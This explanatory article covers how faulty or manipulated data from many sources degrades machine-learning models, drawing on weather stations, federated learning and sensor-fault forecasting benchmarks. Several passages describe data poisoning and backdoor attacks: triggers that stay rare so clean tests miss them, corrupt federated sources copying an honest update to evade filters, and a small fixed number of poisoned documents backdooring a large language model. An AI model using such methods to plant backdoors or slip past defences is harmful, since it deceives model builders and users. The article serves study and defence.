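# Untrustworthy data from many sources and how it corrupts machine-learning models

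## How data from many sources goes wrong

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its builders. To build a model that tells rainy hours from dry ones, they collect records of past weather, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those records. The trained model then uses new data to produce a prediction or a decision. Errors in the records can distort the parameters, and errors in the new data can directly affect the prediction or decision.

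Multi-source data comes from many separate contributors, or sources, such as sensors, phones, hospitals, paid workers, user accounts and websites. A downstream model is one that trains on this data or uses it as input when making decisions. Builders depend on multi-source data because few organisations can gather enough data alone. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes collecting data from outside sources as standard procedure, and its examples include crowdsourcing platforms, websites and social-network profiles. However, nobody guarantees the quality of the data collected this way.

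Weather forecasting is an everyday case. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway), which runs the public forecast service Yr, has about 400 stations of its own. Its slides also list about 1,000 external stations and "many times that" in crowdsourced ones, mostly small home devices from the company Netatmo. Money is the main reason not to build more official stations instead. *Observations from Personal Weather Stations* (2022), a review for a network of 31 European weather services, found that official stations across Europe fall well short of what forecasters want near the ground, which is a reading at least every 15 minutes from stations at most 50 km apart. It also found that the services are unlikely to be able to afford to close the gap.

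Miralles, Mile and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise is Pointless?*, trained a model that predicts rain over the Nordic countries every five minutes, up to two hours ahead, from radar, satellite images, a conventional weather model and readings from Netatmo home stations. Adding the Netatmo readings improved the forecasts at the stations and the predictions of when rain starts, though it did not consistently improve the rain map as a whole. It also made the forecast depend partly on instruments that no meteorologist installed, and according to the MET Norway slides, the new data "has more ways to fail".

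### Four origins and three points of entry

Data from many sources goes wrong for four reasons. The first is transmission errors, in which data is lost, delayed, duplicated or altered between the source and the collector. The second is device faults, in which a measuring device reports wrong values, for example because a sensor sticks or drifts. The third is honest human mistakes. The trade magazine Meteorological Technology International mentions home sensors that sit in the sun or against a warm wall, and sensors that owners take indoors to change the batteries. A sensor that has been indoors keeps giving wrong readings for a while after it goes back outside. In *How useful are crowdsourced air temperature observations?*, Coney (2022) found that a Netatmo sensor registers 63% of a sudden drop in temperature after 12.7 minutes. A sensor moved from a 20°C kitchen to a 0°C garden would still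 read about 7°C at that point. The fourth reason is deliberate manipulation by someone who wants the value to be wrong.

Suppose a weather station reports 30°C when the air is 20°C. A digit may have changed in transmission, the sensor may be failing, its owner may have hung it on a sunny wall, or someone may be holding a lighter under it. The model receives the same reading in all four cases, and nobody can determine the cause from that reading alone.

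Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris jumped by 4°C and 5°C on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. The first jump took twelve minutes, according to Euronews (2026). Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, used that one sensor to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader who had staked $119 on a warm 15 April made a profit of $21,398. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, an analytics firm found no similar spike at any other station in the area, and the French weather service filed a complaint. People online suspected a hairdryer. The police were still investigating in late April. The grounds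 for suspicion were the neighbouring stations' readings, the bet and the trader's later deletion of the account, since the airport reading alone was a believable temperature for a spring evening.

Sometimes a wrong value is identical to a right one. A leaf or an insect in a rain gauge produces a row of zeros, and so does dry weather. The European review calls this case particularly tricky because the obvious remedy is to compare the gauge with radar, which measures rain high above the ground. Miralles and colleagues describe how a radar beam can pass over low rain or pick up rain that evaporates before it lands. Two sources can therefore disagree even when both work properly, so a rule that throws out every odd value will also throw out some correct ones, such as readings from thunderstorms.

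A wrong value can enter through training data, live inputs, or feedback used for retraining, and the damage depends heavily on which. An error in the training data becomes part of the model's parameters and stays there until the builders train the model again. An error in a live input affects the decisions based on it and usually ends when the source recovers. Feedback consists of the ratings, corrections and complaints that builders collect from users and add to the next round of training, so reactions to the current model's outputs shape the next model. One source can supply more than one of these kinds of data. In the Nordic rain model, the Netatmo readings serve both as inputs and as the answers that the model learns to predict. MET Norway also receives several hundred detailed reports from users, and a note it wrote with Netatmo for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2020) describes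 checking them against home stations in areas where the institute has no stations of its own. These reports would count as feedback if the institute retrained a model on them.

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of training data to change what a model learns. The sunny wall doesn't count because it wasn't deliberate. Most of what may have happened in Paris doesn't count either, because heating a sensor to win a bet manipulates a live reading, and a bettor has no interest in what a model later learns from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST, also separates attacks during training from attacks on a model already in use. It doesn't cover accidents, which is reasonable for a security manual, but a builder who finds a strange value doesn't yet know whether it came from an attack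 or an accident.

### Ten thermometers

A single source can shift a mean by any amount. Ten thermometers hang in a room at 20°C. Nine read 20 and one reads −40, so the mean is (9 × 20 − 40) / 10 = 14, six degrees too low. The median is the middle value when the readings are sorted. With ten readings, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 20, so the median is 20. If the bad reading were −4,000, the mean would drop to −382, but the median would still be 20.

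Suppose instead that six thermometers report 30 and four correctly report 20. In sorted order, the fifth and sixth readings are both 30, so the median is 30, which is ten degrees off. The mean, 26, is also wrong but closer. The median is reliable when a minority of sources are bad, however extreme their values, but fails once bad sources are the majority. The same is true of a majority vote among workers who label pictures.

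The chance that many sources fail at once depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that each source goes wrong for its own reasons. If each of ten thermometers has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a given day, independently of the rest, then six or more fail together on about one day in 7,000. But if sunlight through a window heats the wall where six of them hang on one day in ten, those six fail together on one day in ten. This is a shared fault, an error that affects many sources at once because they have a common cause.

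Small errors follow the same logic. If ten thermometers are each off by about a degree, randomly in either direction, most of the error cancels and their mean is typically off by 1/√10, or about 0.3 degrees. With a hundred thermometers, it is typically off by 0.1. But if every thermometer reads one degree too warm, the mean is also one degree too warm, however many thermometers there are. Coney found this kind of error in Britain. The Netatmo sensor was accurate to 0.3°C in the laboratory, but across the national network the home stations read more than 1°C warmer than the Met Office's stations. This suggests that the error comes from where people put the sensors rather than from the sensors themselves, and adding more stations in similar places would not remove it.

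Faults shared by many stations can start outside the sensors. According to the European review, when the owner of a home station does not enter its location, the system may fill one in from the internet address, so several stations can appear to be in the same place. In mid-May 2026, some 400,000 home weather stations stopped working at once. According to franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* (2026), the cause was a commercial dispute between the brand, La Crosse Technology, and the company that broadcast weather information to the devices. Those stations were receiving data rather than supplying it to a model, but a supplier of readings could disappear in the same way, for reasons unrelated to the weather.

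A common cause of errors can also be a person. Sybil identities are apparently separate sources that one party controls, such as a few hundred user accounts with a single owner. Somebody who controls six of the ten thermometers can make most of the readings wrong at any time. The number of sources is therefore of little use without knowing how many are separate, which is hard to know on a website where new accounts are free.

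A targeted error affects only a case that matters to someone, such as one evening, one street or one person. A minority of sources can cause it if they have enough influence on that case, as in Paris, where one sensor was enough to settle the bets.

Weather services guard against bad readings with methods similar to taking a median. MET Norway's "buddy check" compares each station with others nearby and at similar altitude, and excludes it if it deviates far from their average. The check works well against independent errors but badly against shared ones, because the neighbours are wrong too. MET Norway also drops stations that have too few neighbours, which reduces coverage in the sparsely monitored areas where a home station would be most useful.

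Two other kinds of information help where agreement between sources does not. The first is a reference set, a small body of trusted data to compare the rest against, as Coney did with the Met Office's stations. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows mathematically that a small trusted dataset can make it possible to extract accurate information from a much larger one, even when a large part of the larger one is arbitrary. The second is provenance, the record of which source supplied each piece of data and how the data has changed since. For example, if a hundred of a thousand readings are false and all of them come from one of ten thermometers, labelling each reading with its thermometer makes that device stand out. Without the labels, an attacker could have placed the false readings anywhere in the set.

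Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. When an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of a single pooled dataset, there are cases where no learning method gets close to the best possible accuracy, even with unlimited data. This limit need not apply if the attacker instead corrupts a fixed share of the sources and the learner knows which data came from which source. The result concerns what is possible in principle and assumes that the remaining sources are sound, but it is a strong argument for keeping a record of which source supplied which data.

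### Measuring the damage

Three measures of damage recur in the cases below. Average error is the share of wrong answers across all test cases or, for quantities such as temperature, the typical distance from the true value. Error on a chosen target counts only the cases that an attacker targets or that a particular fault affects. Error while a fault is active counts only the period when a source is failing, or the inputs for which it fails.

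A model's average error can barely change while its error on particular inputs rises sharply. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 test images and gets 500 wrong, an average error of 5%. An attacker then poisons its training data so that it misidentifies one particular person, who appears in ten of the images. The model used to get all ten right and now gets all ten wrong. Its error on that person rises from 0 to 100%, but its average error rises only to 5.1%, a change that most builders would put down to chance. Accidental faults can also have little effect on the average. If a sensor fails during 2% of all hours, and a model's error in those hours is 20% instead of 5%, the average over the whole period is 5.3%.

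A model can keep its average accuracy and still be corrupt. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) distinguishes targeted poisoning from indiscriminate poisoning, such as swapping the labels on training examples to lower accuracy across the board. Indiscriminate damage shows up in an ordinary test. The hardest case for such a test is a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small white square. When the square is in the picture, the model returns the label that the attacker picked, and without it the model behaves normally. The attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later present it in a live input.

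Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would disturb the model's ordinary performance and raise suspicion. A rare trigger is also unlikely to turn up in the test data. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) explains that builders test the finished model on clean examples, see it score as well as before, and put it into service. Measuring the error on the chosen target would expose the problem at once, but the tester would have to know the target or the trigger. A maintenance log may show when a sensor was broken, but the tester has no such record of an attack.

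## A controlled test with sixty image sources

The most direct way to measure the damage from bad sources is to corrupt some good ones on purpose. Nikola Konstantinov and Christoph Lampert did this with animal photographs in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*. They trained models to answer 85 yes-or-no questions about the animal in a picture, such as whether it is black. They drew 60 random groups of 500 photographs from a public collection of 37,322 and kept the other 7,322 for testing. One group, the reference set, stayed clean in every run. The other 59 stood in for outside sources, and the researchers corrupted 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 55 or all 59 of them.

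All the bad sources in a run had the same fault, one of six. Konstantinov and Lampert either set every label to the same answer, as a bored worker might, or shuffled the labels within each source, as happens when the rows of a spreadsheet are misaligned. A third fault shuffled the numbers that describe each image, as if the columns were misaligned. The other three affected the photographs themselves: heavy blur, dead pixels (30% of each image turned black or white), and swapped red and blue colour channels. The researchers ran every combination of question, fault and number of bad sources 100 times.

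This is early work, from 2019, and the models are tiny by today's standards. A ready-made image network called ResNet50 helped turn each photograph into 100 numbers. A linear model, which multiplies each number by a parameter and adds up the results, then learned from the sources. We shouldn't expect the exact percentages to hold for a modern network, but anyone with many sources still has to decide whether to merge them, take some kind of median, or give some sources more weight.

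### Weighting the sources

Merging all 60 sources gives a photograph from a ruined source as much influence as one from the reference set. Training on the reference set alone discards the other 59 sources, most of which may be sound. Weighting is a compromise between the two. Each source i gets a weight αᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and a source with a weight of zero has no influence on the model.

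To set the weights, Konstantinov and Lampert first measure how far each source departs from the reference set. Their measure is the discrepancy, the largest gap in error rate that any model of the chosen type has between the two sets of data:

dᵢ = maximum over all models h of | error of h on source i − error of h on the reference set |

If some model gets 10% of the reference set wrong but 55% of a source wrong, that source's discrepancy is at least 0.45. If each possible model has about the same error rate on both, the discrepancy is near zero, and it hardly matters which one a builder trains on.

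Nobody can try every model, so the researchers reverse every label in the source and train one model on the reversed source and the reference set together. Some model can do well on both if the source is bad, but not if it is sound, because a sound source's reversed labels contradict the reference set. The discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of the trained model's error rates on the two sets. In the example, the model gets 10% of the reference labels wrong and 55% of the source's original labels wrong. It therefore gets 45% of the reversed labels wrong, and the discrepancy is 1 − 0.10 − 0.45 = 0.45.

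The next step is to choose the weights that make this expression as small as possible:

Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the number of examples from source i, and λ is a setting the builder chooses. The sum on the left is the average discrepancy, which grows when sources unlike the reference set get a lot of weight. The square root grows when most of the weight rests on few examples, because a model trained on few examples depends more on chance. The expression comes from an upper limit on the model's error that the researchers prove.

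Take two sources of 500 examples each, with discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.45, and let λ be 5.

- With equal weights, the average discrepancy is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.25. The other term is 5 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.158. The total is 0.408.
- With all the weight on the better source, the average discrepancy is 0.05 and the other term is 5 × √(1/500) = 0.224. The total is 0.274.

No split of the weights gives a value below 0.274, so the bad source gets no weight. If it had been as good as its neighbour, with a discrepancy of 0.05, equal weights would have given 0.208 and the builder would have used both. The best split also depends on λ. At λ = 10 the penalty for small samples counts for more, and the best split gives about 9% of the weight to the bad source. A very large λ amounts to merging all the sources. A λ near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the reference set,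 or on the reference set itself if it is one of the sources. Konstantinov and Lampert pick λ by holding back a fifth of the reference set at a time and choosing the value whose model best predicts the held-back part. They then train the final model, with each source counting according to its weight.

The method would miss a handful of poisoned examples that plant a backdoor, because discrepancy depends on error rates across a whole source. Altering 5 of a source's 500 examples can change its discrepancy by at most 0.01. None of the six faults in the experiment was of this kind.

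The method also needs 500 trusted examples, which someone has to check. *Certified Computation from Unreliable Datasets* (Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) instead focuses checking on the records that affect the result most. To verify a sum of positive numbers, its method picks records at random, with probability proportional to their size. If false records make up more than 10% of the sum, each check has more than a 10% chance of finding one, so 44 checks will miss them all less than 1% of the time, regardless of the dataset's size. One of the paper's examples is a 2012 vote in which Walmart let Facebook users choose which store would host the rapper Pitbull, and pranksters sent him to Kodiak, Alaska. Checking where a few voters lived could have exposed the prank. The paper's proofs cover sums, routes and similar calculations, but training a model is harder to certify.

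### What happened as more sources went bad

Testing six faults on 85 questions gives 510 comparisons at each level of corruption, or 85 when every source is clean. Konstantinov and Lampert call weighting significantly better when its average error is lower by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. This standard is demanding, so two methods can differ modestly and still count as tied. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which weighting was significantly better than each alternative. For the median, they trained a separate model on each group and took the middle predicted probability for each test photograph.

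| Bad sources (of 59) | Better than merging all data | Better than the median | Better than the reference set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 99% |
| 10 | 23% | 9% | 99% |
| 20 | 52% | 34% | 97% |
| 30 | 73% | 66% | 95% |
| 40 | 86% | 92% | 93% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% | 87% |
| 55 | 94% | 98% | 64% |
| 59 | 95% | 98% | 0% |

Weighting was never significantly worse than any of the other three methods. Merging did just as well when all the sources were clean, but it did worse in about a quarter of comparisons when ten sources were bad and in more than half when twenty were bad.

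These averages combine faults with very different effects. With 20 bad sources, merging was significantly worse than weighting on 82 of the 85 questions when all the bad labels were the same, on 51 when the labels were shuffled, and on only 2 when the photographs were blurred. As with the ten thermometers, the likely reason is that identical labels all push the model in one direction, whereas shuffled labels partly cancel out and blurred photographs keep their correct labels.

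The share of bad examples in each bad source also matters. When the researchers altered only a fifth of the examples in each bad source, merging was never significantly worse than weighting if there were 40 or fewer bad sources, and with more it was worse in at most 2 of 510 comparisons. Even when all 59 sources had this milder fault, the reference set alone was significantly worse than weighting in 404 comparisons. Discarding every source that contained some errors would usually have produced a worse model.

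The median does slightly worse than merging when there are no bad sources, better when there are 10 to 30, and worse again when there are 40 or more. Suppose 20 of the 60 models give a probability that is far too high. The median, halfway between the 30th and 31st values, now sits three quarters of the way up the sound models' values instead of in the middle. It is too high, but still within the range of the sound models' predictions. With 40 bad models, the bad ones are in the majority and the median fails, as it did with the thermometers. The failure can be abrupt. The researchers also tried a geometric median, which finds a central point among the models' parameters. When all the bad labels were the same, it did significantly worse than weighting on 4 of the 85 questions with 10 bad sources, on 19 with 20, and on all 85 with 30.

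Weighting can work even when more than half the sources are bad because it compares sources with the reference set rather than with the majority. With 55 bad sources, it made enough use of the four sound ones to beat the reference set alone in 64% of comparisons. With all 59 bad, it tied with the reference set every time, which was the best result to hope for.

Sources can also be unhelpful without being wrong. In another experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert trained models to tell positive from negative reviews of 957 Amazon products. For each product, they used 100 of its own reviews as the reference set, added 100 uncorrupted reviews of every other product, and tested on 500 more. The average error was 0.289 with weighting, 0.301 with the reference set alone and 0.312 with all the data merged. Simply adding the 95,600 reviews of other products therefore increased the error, while weighting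 them reduced it slightly.

The gain is small, about six fewer mistakes in 500 reviews than with the reference set alone. A much simpler method, which rescales each product's data to the same average and spread before merging, reduced the error to 0.298. This achieved more than half of the improvement over plain merging without calculating any discrepancies. The median methods did worse than plain merging, with errors between 0.325 and 0.329.

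### Why merging first loses the guarantee

An attacker who knew about the weighting would look for a fault that it misses, and no experiment can try every fault. Mathematical proofs can cover every possible attack at once. The older proofs are discouraging, and Konstantinov and colleagues describe two of them. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an attacker controls each example with probability α, no training method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), however much data there is. For α = 0.1, this limit is 11.1%.

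A made-up case shows where the floor comes from. Two rules for deciding whether an animal lives in water agree on everything except seals, which appear in one genuine photograph in nine. A model builder collects 1,000 photographs, and an attacker replaces 100 of them with photographs of seals labelled "land". The 900 genuine photographs include about 100 seals labelled "water", so the two labels are tied and the builder cannot tell from the data which is correct. If the builder picks the wrong rule, the model will misclassify every seal, or 11.1% of genuine photographs. Collecting a million photographs would not help if the attacker replaced the same share, because the labels would still be tied at 100,000 each.

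Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) considered a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to alter. Against this attacker, no method can get the error below 2α more than half the time, where α is the fraction of the data that is corrupt. If a tenth of the data is corrupt, that limit is 20%.

The same 1,000 photographs could instead come from ten sources of 100 each, one of which belongs to the attacker. The other nine sources each contain about 11 photographs of seals, all labelled "water". The attacker's source contains only seals, all labelled "land". The two labels are still tied at about 100 seal photographs each, but nine of the ten sources label seals "water".

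Konstantinov and colleagues turn this into a general procedure that needs no reference set. They measure the discrepancy between every pair of sources, keep each source that is close to at least half of the others, and train on everything they keep. Honest sources pass because they are in the majority and resemble one another. A corrupt source can pass only if it closely resembles at least one honest source, in which case it can do little harm. As long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, the error approaches the best possible as each source supplies more data, so the floor disappears.

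The guarantee no longer holds when half or more of the sources are corrupt. The corrupt sources can then agree with one another as well as the honest ones do, so comparing sources cannot show which group is right. Methods that estimate crowd workers' reliability from their agreement with each other face a similar problem. A reference set can identify the honest group, as it did in the runs with 55 bad sources.

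A builder who merges the sources first loses the guarantee, even if the attacker is still restricted to a fixed set of sources. In the seal example, merging removes the nine-to-one vote and leaves only the tie. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that this holds for any training method. If a share α of the sources is corrupt, there are cases in which a perfect model exists but the error after merging exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) more than one time in twenty. For one corrupt source in ten, this threshold is 1.4%, which is far less than 11.1%, but more data will not remove this error either.

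The guarantee also depends on how much data each source supplies. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the extra error in the procedure shrinks in step with

1/√(km) + α/√m

where k is the number of honest sources and m is the number of examples per source. With 60 sources of 500 examples, ten of them corrupt, the two terms are about 0.006 and 0.007. (These are relative sizes, not error rates.) An honest source working alone would have 1/√500, or 0.045, so it gains a lot by joining in, even with ten bad partners. If every source supplies four times as many examples, both terms halve. If instead there are a hundred times as many sources, and a sixth of them are still corrupt, the left-hand term falls to 0.0006 but the right-hand one stays at 0.007.

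No method can avoid this entirely. Konstantinov and colleagues show that in some cases the error will exceed α/(8m) more than one time in twenty, however many sources there are, where α is the fraction of sources that are corrupt and m is the number of examples from each source. With a tenth of the sources corrupt, this threshold is 0.0025% if each source supplies 500 examples, but 1.25% if each supplies one. A source with a single example offers nothing to compare, so knowing where the example came from doesn't help, and a million accounts that cast one vote each are in effect a single pooled dataset.

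These results are of limited use because the proofs ignore computing time and assume that all honest sources draw from the same population. Searching for the largest gap in error rate is much harder with a big neural network than with a linear model. The animal photographs met the assumption about sources because the researchers divided them among the sources at random, but this seldom happens outside a laboratory. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give the example of hospitals. Large ones have more data and misdiagnose less often, and people with different diseases go to different hospitals. An honest specialist clinic may look like a corrupt source, and a filter could throw out the only good data on a rare disease. Weighting has the same weakness if the reference set contains no patients with that disease.

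Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao that when honest sources see different inputs but would label any given input the same way, a builder can learn a reliable separate model for each source, but not a single reliable model shared by all of them.

### Are the corrupted shares realistic?

Ten bad sources out of 60 is already a sixth, and people disagree about whether an attacker could ever control such a large share. Most of the argument concerns federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to some of the sources, often phones. Each source trains the model a little further on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and begins another round. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses this method to train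 a model that predicts the next word. Since the data never leaves the phone, Google cannot inspect it for errors.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, think that researchers have been testing unrealistic attacks. Earlier work on attacks that lower overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of the sources were corrupt. Gboard has about a billion installations, so corrupting even 25% of them would take 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at $25 each. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of sources for an attacker who can only feed false data to the phones, and at 0.01% for one who can break into them and send back any update.

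They then measured the damage at those shares, with plain averaging and no defence. False data at 0.1% lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%, and on small photographs from 86.6% to 85.1%. Manipulated updates at 0.01% lowered the same figures to 73.4% and 82.9%. Elsewhere the paper puts the losses on handwriting at about 5 points for false data and 2 points for manipulated updates, and does not explain the discrepancy. The losses are not larger mainly because the server picks its sources at random. In the handwriting test it chose 50 out of 34,000 in each of 500 rounds, so at 0.01% a corrupt source would be chosen in only two or three rounds.

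Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", which seems generous, because losing ten points of accuracy to one source in ten thousand is a lot. They also record the best accuracy the model reached in any round, and they acknowledge that one manipulated update of unlimited size can completely wreck an averaged model. To recover the recorded accuracy after that, someone would have to notice the damage and go back to an earlier version.

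Their case is much stronger when the server uses norm-bounding, a simple defence that limits each source's influence by shrinking any update above a fixed size before averaging. Accuracy then fell by less than one point, even with 1% of the sources corrupt. The defence also adds almost no computation. However, only two of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues list have any built-in defence against corrupt updates.

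Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, base the low shares on the assumption that the service already keeps out fake accounts, or Sybil identities. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning, but many services have not done so. Houmansadr, who co-wrote that paper, partly corrects it in *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which treats fake accounts and compromised phones separately. Taking over real phones is expensive, so less than 1% is plausible for Gboard or Apple's Siri. Where an app runs on less secure software, one computer can pretend to be many phones, and shares above 10% become possible. Some recent work still tests a wide range. *XFED* (2026) covers shares from 1% to 30%, and in one of its tests the damage more than tripled as the share rose from 5% to 20%.

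Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, so their results don't cover backdoors. Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of sources corrupt. They gave the sources uneven data, slow devices and unreliable connections, and had the server choose ten out of 100 at random in each round. Attacks that had worked almost every time under ideal conditions became erratic. Some failed on tables of records, and adding more corrupt sources did not reliably make the attacks more successful. In one case the backdoor worked but ordinary accuracy collapsed, which any builder would notice. Several attacks still succeeded most of the time on photographs and text. These results don't settle what would happen to Gboard, because the tests used no defences and 10% is a hundred times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false data.

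The defences are also hard to compare, because researchers had usually tested each one on its own against only a few attacks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, therefore built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. One of the attacks exploits the differences between honest sources. The corrupt sources all copy one honest source's update, so that it counts many times over and the other honest sources' updates count for less. This is hard for a filter to detect because the copied update is genuine.

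A nearly constant number of poisoned documents can also be enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model, however large the rest of the training data is, so the percentage of poisoned data can be the wrong measure to use.

The cost of buying phones limits only deliberate attacks. A faulty software update can swap the red and blue channels on every camera that installs it, so half of the sources can go bad on the same night. For faults of this kind, 30 bad sources out of 59 is quite realistic.

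## Road detectors and air monitors that fail

In Konstantinov and Lampert's experiment, bad sources, including ones with dead pixels, harmed the model during training. A sensor can also fail later, when a sound model is already deployed and using its readings as live inputs.

Public records from road detectors and air monitors often have gaps. *CoSTI* (2025) reports that 8.10% of readings are missing for 207 road detectors in Los Angeles. *Higher-order Spatio-temporal Physics-incorporated Graph Neural Network for Multivariate Time Series Imputation* (2024) reports that 25.67% are missing for 437 air-quality stations in 43 Chinese cities.

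### What a broken sensor reports

Some faulty sensors shut down, but others keep reporting wrong values. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) lists the five most common kinds of wrong values as outliers, spikes, stuck values, high noise and drift. Readings can also go missing or arrive with the wrong timestamp. The table shows what each fault might do to eight hourly readings from an imaginary air monitor.

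| Fault | What happens | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20, 22, 24, 26, 25, 23, 21, 20 |
| Outlier | One reading is far outside the expected range | 20, 22, 24, 90, 25, 23, 21, 20 |
| Spike | Readings change much too fast for a short time | 20, 22, 45, 80, 50, 23, 21, 20 |
| Stuck value | The sensor repeats one value | 20, 22, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 |
| High noise | Readings scatter more than usual | 20, 22, 13, 35, 17, 31, 12, 27 |
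| Drift | The error grows slowly | 20, 22, 25, 28, 28, 27, 26, 26 |
| Missing data | No reading arrives | 20, 22, –, –, –, 23, 21, 20 |
| Mistimed data | Readings appear two hours late | 17, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 25, 23 |

A simple range check would catch the 90 and the 80 but pass every value in the drifting, stuck and mistimed series, because each one is believable for this monitor. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, in *Sensor Faults* (2010), note that a badly calibrated thermometer can be wrong by the same amount all day and still show a normal daily rise and fall. They considered it an open problem to detect such an error without true values for comparison. The causes of faults they list are damaged sensors, short circuits, low batteries and bad calibration. On one lake, a faulty converter board made a sensor report four to five times the real chlorophyll concentration.

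Missing data is also a problem because most forecasting models need a number in every position. Many traffic datasets mark gaps with zero, so *GAS-PFN* (2026) follows the usual practice of leaving zeros out of both training and scoring. But an empty road at four in the morning also has a traffic flow of zero, so this rule probably discards some correct readings. The zeros from a blocked rain gauge are ambiguous in the same way. A deployed system usually fills the gap with the sensor's last reading or its long-run average, and the model then processes that number like any other.

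### Eight faults in four sets of readings

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, built a standard test of what these faults do to forecasts, called SensorFault-Bench. It uses four sets of real hourly readings:

- an air-quality station in Beijing, where the task is to predict fine-particle pollution for the next six hours from 12 inputs
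- a wind turbine, where the task is to predict power output for the next six hours from 65 inputs
- an electricity transformer with seven inputs, all of which the model must predict for the next 96 hours
- 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area that record how much of the time vehicles occupy a lane, again with all of them to predict for 96 hours

Each forecast uses the previous 96 hours of readings. Windmann and colleagues trained the models on data with no added faults, then corrupted the 96-hour history and compared the forecasts with the real outcome. Any rise in error therefore comes from the corrupted input.

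The test simulates eight faults, one at a time. Four change the values: a constant offset (called drift), attenuation that shrinks a sensor's swings, random noise, and a spike lasting one hour. Two stretch or compress time in half of the history. The last two are stuck sensors and a gap in all sensors at once, which the test fills by repeating the last reading. A severity between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each forecast, sets the strength of the fault. For noise, 0 means none and 1 means random errors as large as the sensor's normal variation. For every fault except the gap, a higher severity also affects more sensors, up to half of them.

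Error here means mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Each sensor's normal variation counts as 1, so a forecaster that always gave the long-run average would score roughly 1. Degradation is the error with the fault divided by the error without it. A degradation of 1.25 means the squared error is 25% higher and the typical miss is about 12% larger.

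The increase in error from noise can be calculated for the simplest forecaster, which repeats the last reading. Noise of severity s adds s² to the squared error of an affected sensor, and about s/2 of the sensors are affected. The average of s² × s/2 over all severities from 0 to 1 is 1/8, or 0.125. The measured increases were 0.124 in Beijing and 0.125 at the wind turbine. A trained model can do better by using readings from other hours and other sensors, but it can also do worse. In Beijing, noise added 0.207 to the error of DLinear, a linear model.

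The table gives each model's error on clean inputs, followed by its error under whichever of the eight faults hurt it most.

| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Transformer | Bay Area roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating past readings | 0.353 → 0.477 | 0.389 → 0.514 | 0.634 → 0.817 | 1.270 → 1.537 |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 | 0.340 → 0.428 | 0.438 → 0.548 | 0.684 → 0.806 |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 | 0.346 → 0.368 | 0.664 → 0.707 | 0.726 → 0.932 |
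| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 | 0.336 → 0.397 | 0.462 → 0.562 | 0.575 → 0.728 |
| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 | 0.353 → 0.443 | 0.475 → 0.555 | 0.631 → 0.814 |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 | 0.354 → 0.426 | 0.431 → 0.566 | 0.453 → 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 | 0.401 → 0.466 | 0.496 → 0.718 | 0.602 → 1.150 |

Noise was the worst fault for most models on the Beijing and turbine data. Stuck sensors did the most harm to five of the seven models on the transformer data, and missing data did the most harm to six of the seven on the road data. Mistimed data was not the worst fault for any model in the table.

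The choice of what to predict explains part of this pattern. When Windmann and colleagues had the models predict only the transformer's oil temperature instead of all seven quantities, the worst fault for every model at 96 hours changed from stuck or missing data to altered values. At six hours, the worst fault multiplied the error by 5.6 to 7.5. Oil temperature is so easy to predict six hours ahead that the error on clean data was only about 0.02, and even a little noise in the input adds much more error than that.

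### Choosing a model by its clean error

Builders usually pick the model with the lowest error on clean inputs, but the table shows that another model can do better when the inputs are faulty. For the Bay Area roads, PatchTST was the best model on clean inputs, but missing data raised its error by 68%, and ModernTCN then did slightly better. At the wind turbine, ModernTCN and DLinear had slightly lower error than GRU on clean inputs but higher error under their worst faults.

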